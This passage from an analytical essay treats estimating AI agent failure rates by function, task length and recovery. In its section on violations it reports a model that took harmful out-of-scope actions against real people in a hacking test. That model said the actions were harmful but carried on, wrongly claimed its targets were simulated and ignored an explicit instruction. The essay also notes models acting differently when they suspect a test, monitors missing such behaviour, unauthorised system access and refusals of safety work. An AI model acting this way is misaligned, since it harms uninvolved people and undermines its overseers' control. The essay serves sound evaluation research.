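Crews recovered 7 of 23 errors in detection and execution but only 5 of 42 in understanding and decisionmaking. These add up to 12 recovered errors, although the NRC's summary gives 13. The difference in recovery could be because a crew that misunderstands an emergency tends to misread later evidence in the same way. But the numbers are small. If the function made no difference, chance alone would favour detection and execution this strongly about 7% of the time, assuming errors by the same crew are independent.

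With these recovery rates, the task in the 20-step example fails 69% of the time. Using the overall recovery rate of 12 in 65 for every function gives 68%, so recording recovery by function barely changes this prediction. The low overall rate matters far more, because the same task would fail 50% of the time if the agent recovered from half of its failures.

A second study suggests that a single recovery rate per function is too coarse. Jang and colleagues had 48 people carry out emergency tasks with on-screen controls and sorted their execution errors into eight types. People recovered from 93% of wrong screen selections, 50% of wrong device selections and 2% of delayed operations. A wrong screen is probably easy to notice, while nobody can undo a delay. An agent with similar recovery rates that failed at execution in 1% of its attempts would leave failures uncorrected in 0.07% of attempts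 if every failure was a wrong screen selection, and in 0.98%, or 14 times as many, if every failure was a delay.

A recovery rate also depends on what counts as a recovery. Another study covered 17 maintenance errors at nuclear plants. Scheduled tests found nine, staff found three by chance, and five were discovered only when someone needed the equipment. The NRC's draft gives the recovery rate as 9 in 17 in one place and 12 in 17 in another, apparently because the second figure includes the chance discoveries. Evaluators face the same choice when an AI agent finds its own mistake by chance, and they shouldn't assume that it would do so again in a new task.

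AI evaluators could measure recovery directly by inserting errors, as Who&When Pro did. Who&When Pro discarded some runs because the agent still succeeded, but evaluators could use such runs to estimate how often agents recover from or withstand each type of error. The estimate is the share of inserted errors of that type that did not make the task fail.

### Predicting from task length instead

A simpler approach is to skip functions and predict success from the length of the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), this time strongly predicted whether a model succeeded. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,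 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November 2026 with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), leading models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is a constant hazard, and it means that success falls exponentially with length:

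chance of success = 0.5^(task length / time horizon)

This is the combination rule in another form. If every step has the same independent failure rate, each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same number. The agent in the 20-step example has a half-life of about ten steps. We can therefore use data on task length to test whether it is realistic to treat an agent's steps as independent and equally risky.

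The hazard rate doesn't seem to stay constant over a task. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had replaced the constant hazard with a curve that raises the fraction in the exponent to a power k. A k of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a k below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every model's k was significantly below 1, and most were around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

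OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports October rates of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four to eight. If the hazard were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so the second rate would be about 21%.

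The hazard can fall even if agents don't become more careful as they go. In the earlier example where one run in five was hard, the failure rate is 6.8% at the first step but 2.4% among runs that survive ten steps. It falls because most of the hard runs have already failed, not because either kind of run became safer. METR's curves compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when an agent failed, so we can't use them to distinguish between these explanations. Both explanations contradict the assumption that every step carries the same independent risk.

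The shape of the curve greatly affects predictions for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, about a working week, the two versions of Ord's formula give these results.

| Prediction | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 98% | 93% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 87% | 77% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% |
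| Longest task with 99% success | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-hazard curve but, by Ord's account, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. We can't tell from the data which curve is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. So a hospital that can tolerate only a 1% failure rate can't use a time horizon to determine whether an AI is reliable enough.

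The middle of the curve is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Difficulty for the AI also rises unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

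Horizons also transfer poorly to other kinds of work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those for actual work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He converted scores on a general capability index into horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even within OpenAI, estimated success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of that range may reflect differences in task length, but a model based only on length predicts the same success rate for any two tasks that take a person equally long.

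Task length is the better predictor for forecasting progress or making a first guess at how long a job to give an agent. It requires only how long a person takes on each task and a record of the agent's passes and failures, and the measured success rates already include the effects of any clustering of errors and recovery from them. Function failure rates suit design decisions, such as whether to shorten a document, add a check or replace an agent's search tool. A time horizon can't show which of these changes would help, because none of them predictably changes how long a person would need.

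Evaluators could use both by running the agent on a sample of whole tasks and comparing its failure rate with the rule's prediction. If the rule predicts 76% and the agent fails 50% of the time, either recovery or clustering could explain the gap. The traces can help distinguish them, since recovered errors appear in successful runs and clustered errors are concentrated in failed ones. Until someone has made that comparison for similar tasks, the fourth premise is better support for estimating which repair would help most than for estimating the failure rate of an untested job.

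## How function boundaries can mislead

Even when annotators agree perfectly on which function failed, the failure rates can mislead, because one function may cover failures that behave differently. Such a rate could lead someone to choose the wrong repair, prefer the worse of two models, skip a necessary test or see progress where there was none.

### One label, several causes

Suppose an agent has to find warnings in software logs and drug allergies in patient notes, and misses 50 of 500 items in each. The warnings are scattered among thousands of other log lines, while the missed allergies are written as "PCN", doctors' abbreviation for penicillin, which the agent passes over. Annotators file all 100 misses under detection because the agent never mentions the relevant line in either case.

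The developer then makes the agent read documents in short pieces. Misses in the logs fall to 15, but misses in the notes stay at 50. The pooled rate drops from 10% to 6.5%. A hospital that relied on that rate would expect about a third fewer missed allergies but see no improvement.

The best remedy is to test a repair in each setting before relying on it in both. For someone choosing repairs, two failures belong together if the same change fixes them. By this standard, the database should record "line buried in a long document" and "abbreviation not recognised" as separate failure modes, and the second may belong under the function of understanding instead.

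Psychological tests of language models have the same problem. The n-back test, one of the working-memory tasks Hou and colleagues used, asks whether a letter matches the one two or three steps earlier. The earlier letters stay in the model's input, so a larger memory could hardly help. Yet the models reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters in the two-step version, compared with 7% for people. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed the test because they misunderstood the instructions. A developer who saw only a low "working memory" score would probably try to fix the wrong thing.

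Some failures don't come from a single faulty function. Fang and colleagues point out that a model can fail a reasoning task because it doesn't coordinate abilities that each work well alone. Improving any one of those abilities would then do little to fix the failure.

### A pooled rate can rank models backwards

Suppose evaluators compare how often two models miss a relevant line in short documents, which are easy, and in long ones, which are hard.

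| Model | Easy cases missed | Hard cases missed | All cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 of 100 (1%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |
| Y | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |

Model X has a lower failure rate than Y on both kinds of document, but its pooled rate is three times as high because nine-tenths of its cases were hard, compared with a tenth of Y's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It could easily occur in a database of AI failures, since developers have reason to test stronger models on harder benchmarks. An agent that gets through the early steps of a task also faces later steps that a weaker agent never reaches.

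Evaluators can correct the comparison by applying both models' rates to the same mix of cases. In a hospital where one document in five is long, X would miss 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, and Y would miss 4.0%. X would miss less often than Y for any mix shared by both models. The counts are too small to show that X is better, since two equally good models could easily differ by this much. The pooled rates make Y look better, but the counts give no support to that conclusion.

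The correction would be wrong if the agents had made the cases easy or hard themselves. Suppose both agents received the same 1,000 long logs. Y usually searched for the word "warning" and read a few lines around it, while X usually read the whole log. X's cases would then be hard because of its own poor method, and the fair comparison would be 91 misses against 30. Evaluators should therefore adjust for difficulty that comes with the task, such as log length, but not for difficulty that the agent creates, such as how much it chooses to read.

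### Success at hard tasks doesn't guarantee success at easy ones

A person who can plan a week's travel for a group can almost certainly count the travellers, so an employer doesn't need to test both. The same assumption is unsafe for an agent. Fang and colleagues use the term "ability inversion" for a model that does well on tasks people consider advanced but is unreliable at basic ones, such as counting or simple manipulation of symbols. The studies they cite date from 2024, and newer models may have overcome those particular weaknesses, but there is still no guarantee that a model's abilities depend on each other as a person's do.

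Hou and colleagues provide more recent examples, although most of the models they tested were small. When the models had to name a colour label and ignore a conflicting colour word, their accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. The models correctly answered 77% of questions about a character's false belief, and people correctly answered 98%. Yet the same models beat people on the longest lists in the digit task.

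These differences matter when a function has no data of its own. On the NRC's list, the lowest error probability for detection is a tenth of the one for understanding, so an evaluator might assume that an agent also detects more reliably than it understands. Or suppose an agent fails at planning in 2% of travel bookings and miscounts the passengers in 4%. An evaluator who tests only planning and assumes the agent counts correctly will predict a 2% failure rate, but the actual rate is about 5.9% if the failures are independent.

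Human difficulty, measured by the time a person needs for a task, predicts a model's success fairly well on average, as METR's work on time horizons shows. But an average over many tasks doesn't justify leaving out a basic test for a particular job. Such tests are usually short and cheap, so the simplest remedy is to run them. Fang and colleagues also mention that models can fail when experimenters change the rules of a familiar task, so evaluators should include altered versions, such as counting passengers under an unusual definition of a child.

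### Boundaries move when the agent changes

New tools and methods can change which function a task needs. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions from memory and gets 100 wrong. Its developer then adds a search engine without changing the model. The agent now looks up the 800 questions that are harder for it and answers the other 200 from memory.

| Setup | Questions answered from memory | Questions looked up | All questions |
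|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 100 wrong of 1,000 (10%) | – | 10% wrong |
| With search | 4 wrong of 200 (2%) | 40 wrong of 800 (5%) | 4.4% wrong |

The failure rate for recall has fallen from 10% to 2% because the model now uses its memory only for the questions it knows best. The memory itself has not changed. Detection seems to have worsened because the agent has 40 new failures at finding facts on web pages, but the agent as a whole is more than twice as reliable. A chart of either function's failure rate over time would mislead, even though the rates are correct.

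Built-in memory can also move a failure from one category to another. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction, in which a model on a long task summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. In the earlier example, a customer's parcel must arrive by 12 June. If simple software cuts the early messages, the agent loses the date through no choice of its own. If the agent writes the summary and omits the date, it has chosen badly what to keep. After an update from the first method to the second, an evaluator might see decision-making get worse and retention improve, even if the agent forgot as many dates as before.

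Longer reasoning may have a similar effect. Only three of the models Hou and colleagues tested wrote out their reasoning before answering. Those three were also the only ones that beat people at telling true n-back matches from near misses, where the same letter had appeared at the wrong distance. Three models are too few to show that reasoning caused this, but writing out each comparison could plausibly turn a test of tracking letters into a test of following a procedure.

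Defining functions by what the work demands reduces the problem. If the function is "obtain the correct fact by any available means", the failure rate in the example falls from 10% to 4.4%, which describes the improvement fairly. When an update adds a tool, evaluators should also run the new version with the tool switched off. In the example, this would produce the same 100 errors as before and show that memory had not improved. When testing a new model, they should also run the old version on the same questions while its developer still offers it.

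### When a failure is not a lapse

The failures so far have all been lapses, in which the agent tried to do the work and made a mistake. Other agents competently do something they should not do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection, and the model took harmful actions against real people uninvolved in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs.

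Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI recreated the most serious case in a simulation. They restored the model to a point just before it acted and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that its target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked it about the situation or let it continue. When asked, the model usually said the action would be harmful and out of bounds once it had about four of these additions. But when they let it continue, it went ahead in every run they observed, even with all 16. It also went ahead in 3 of 25 runs where its summary of earlier work included an explicit instruction not to. Six of the seven models tested this way often took actions that they called harmful when asked separately.

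In the booking agent's reruns, supplying the missing line or the correct diagnosis was enough to fix a lapse. In this case, the model had the facts and could state the right interpretation, but its actions didn't change. Classifying this as a failure of understanding would suggest giving the model better information, which didn't fix the problem in the experiment.

But calling it deliberate misconduct may be an overstatement. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the harmful runs included explicit reasoning about harm. In the other runs, the model may not have considered the consequences until a question prompted it to. Mythos 5 also often stated that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. Its clearly invalid reasons always favoured a simulation over real people. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches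 the conclusion that lets it continue. But a model that had practised mainly on simulated exercises might have the same bias without that motive.

Safety engineers have long distinguished errors, where a worker unintentionally departs from the correct action, from violations, where the worker knowingly breaks a rule. Violations are usually not meant to cause harm. For example, a worker might skip a check to save time. Human reliability analysis deals mainly with errors. Analysts tend to account for routine violations through context factors such as work practices, and to leave sabotage to plant security. This division depends partly on knowing what the worker intended, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for a model whose stated reasons may be unreliable.

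Adding a category for violations to the function database would keep all the evidence together and avoid disputes about where ambiguous cases belong. But a violation is not another kind of work that a task demands. Its failure rate also needs a different denominator, the number of occasions when breaking a limit would have helped the agent reach its goal, and an easy task may contain no such occasions.

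Violations are also harder to pool, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. An agent that overlooks a warning in a log probably has no comparable reason to overlook fewer warnings during tests. Checks may also be less effective against violations. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's mistaken reasoning made it look acceptable.

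A separate database with the same record format therefore seems better. Its entry rule should depend on what an observer can see, such as whether the agent exceeded a stated limit or harmed someone outside the task. Intent can have its own field, which allows "unknown". A case that also involves a clear misreading can go into both databases, with the two records linked so that nobody counts them as two events.

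Refusals also need separate treatment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four leading models working on safety research, but two of them frequently refused to take part. If a benchmark counts a refusal as a failed task, an annotator might record a failure of decision-making or action execution. The refusal may be a mistake, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would have done the work.

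### What neuroscientists learned from revising their categories

Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for two decades about a similar problem. They call a list of mental processes and the relationships between them a "cognitive ontology". In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that the traditional lists fitted brain scans poorly, because tasks with no obvious mental process in common often activated the same regions. They proposed a new list based partly on what each region can do.

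Anderson's *Mining the Brain for a New Taxonomy of the Mind* (2015) reviews the debate that followed. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) summarises Anderson's account as three positions. Conservatives expect small changes to the familiar list of mental categories to be enough. Moderates would let brain data merge or remove categories. Radicals expect to need very different categories, such as the six unfamiliar dimensions that Russell Poldrack and colleagues proposed to predict brain activity, which is Anderson's example. *Refocusing neuroscience* goes further, urging researchers to move away from mental categories towards complex behaviour.

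Some of the best evidence for revising function boundaries comes from behaviour. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, gave 522 people 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires. Many of these were supposed to measure self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals. Neither task results nor questionnaire answers could predict the other. The questionnaires explained an average of 10% of the variation in outcomes such as smoking, debt and mental health, and the tasks explained 1%. Eisenberg and colleagues warn of "jingle fallacies", in which people assume that two things are the same because they share a name.

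The study by Eisenberg and colleagues also shows how a narrow set of tests can make a category look real. Psychologists use the time people need to cancel an action as a measure of inhibition. In this study, it varied with the time people need to see a signal and move a finger. Eisenberg and colleagues think that without measures of that simpler delay, they would probably have found a separate factor and interpreted it as inhibition. Evaluators who collected only detection tests could make the same mistake about detection. They would need tests of other functions to see whether the detection results differ from the rest.

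There is also good evidence for keeping familiar terms. Many of the groups Eisenberg and colleagues found in the questionnaires matched existing concepts, such as sensation seeking. In *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates* (Eich, Parker and colleagues, 2020), adults under 40 did twelve tasks in a brain scanner. Their scores fell into four conventional groups (memory for events, reasoning, speed and vocabulary), and patterns of brain activity also supported a division into four. *Discovering Relations Between Mind, Brain, and Mental Disorders Using Topic Mapping* (Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues, 2012) searched a large collection of brain studies for patterns and confirmed many existing ideas as well as adding new ones.

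Data alone can't settle where the boundaries between functions belong. Piai and colleagues explain that to ask whether two tasks use the same brain mechanism, researchers must first decide how much detail to ignore and where the mechanism ends. Both decisions depend on what they already think the function is. For example, two tasks may activate the same region on a scan but produce different electrical signals there, and whether they share a mechanism depends on which measurement matters. Piai and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct list of functions, and that different purposes may need different lists. In *Cognitive Ontology*, the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi also argues against reducing mental categories to neural ones, because scientists define the two kinds of category on different grounds.

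A list made entirely from data can also be hard to use. Eisenberg and colleagues could not name four of the 15 groups they found among the task measures, and they advise caution because small changes in the analysis moved some measures to other groups. With familiar words, a hospital manager at least knows what kind of failure to expect. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* keeps terms such as "planning" for this reason, but warns that they don't imply human-like thought.

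For a failure database, the sensible compromise is to keep the broad functions stable and revise the failure modes and context factors more freely. This fits the earlier finding that lists derived from different agent systems shared few detailed codes but many broad families. AI evaluators can judge a revision by its practical results without waiting for agreement about a model's inner mechanisms. A new boundary is worth adopting if it passes the same test as a new context factor, or if it groups failures that the same repair fixes.

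### Safeguards for a database that will change

Evaluators should keep the raw traces as well as the labels, because they can't revise a category without going back to the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found that the search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident from seven months earlier. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If Anthropic had stored only the results of its first search, it could not have corrected them.

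Old records can also serve purposes that nobody foresaw. Eisenberg and colleagues published the individual responses from their tests in 2019, and seven years later Hou and colleagues used them to compare people with language models on five tasks, which they could not have done with only averages for "self-regulation".

Stored traces can contain private information or details of security weaknesses. AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers from each organization read the full transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. A shared database could do the same, but people who relabel the redacted traces may not be able to tell why a failure occurred.

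Annotators should record which version of the category list they used for each label. Suppose the first version counts checking one's work as part of action execution, and an agent fails at action execution 50 times in 1,000 opportunities. The second version makes verification a separate function and moves 200 of those opportunities, including 20 of the failures, into it. The failure rate for action execution then drops from 5% to 3.75%, although the agent's behavior is the same.

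| Version of the list | Action execution | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | Not separate |
| Second | 30 of 800 (3.8%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Execution seems to have improved by a quarter, although the agent did the same work. To avoid this mistake, evaluators should relabel the old traces, or at least a random sample of them, and show both the old and new labels for the period when the list of functions changed.

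A table that converts old names to new ones usually won't be enough. *Measuring processes of change in behavioural interventions* reclassified a set of psychological questionnaires under a new list of processes that change people's behaviour. It confirmed 397 links between questionnaires and processes, removed 309 and added 289. The old list had a single category for "goals", while the new list had five, including setting a goal and judging its importance, so nobody could tell from the old label alone which of the five applied to a questionnaire.

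Finally, evaluators should publish the failures and opportunities for each benchmark alongside any pooled rate. Readers could then see when a pooled rate hides a gap like the one between typed commands and screen control, and give more weight to the benchmark that most resembles their own job. Evaluators should also separate the counts by difficulty, even where this leaves only a few failures in each group, because a single benchmark can contain different proportions of easy and hard cases for different agents.
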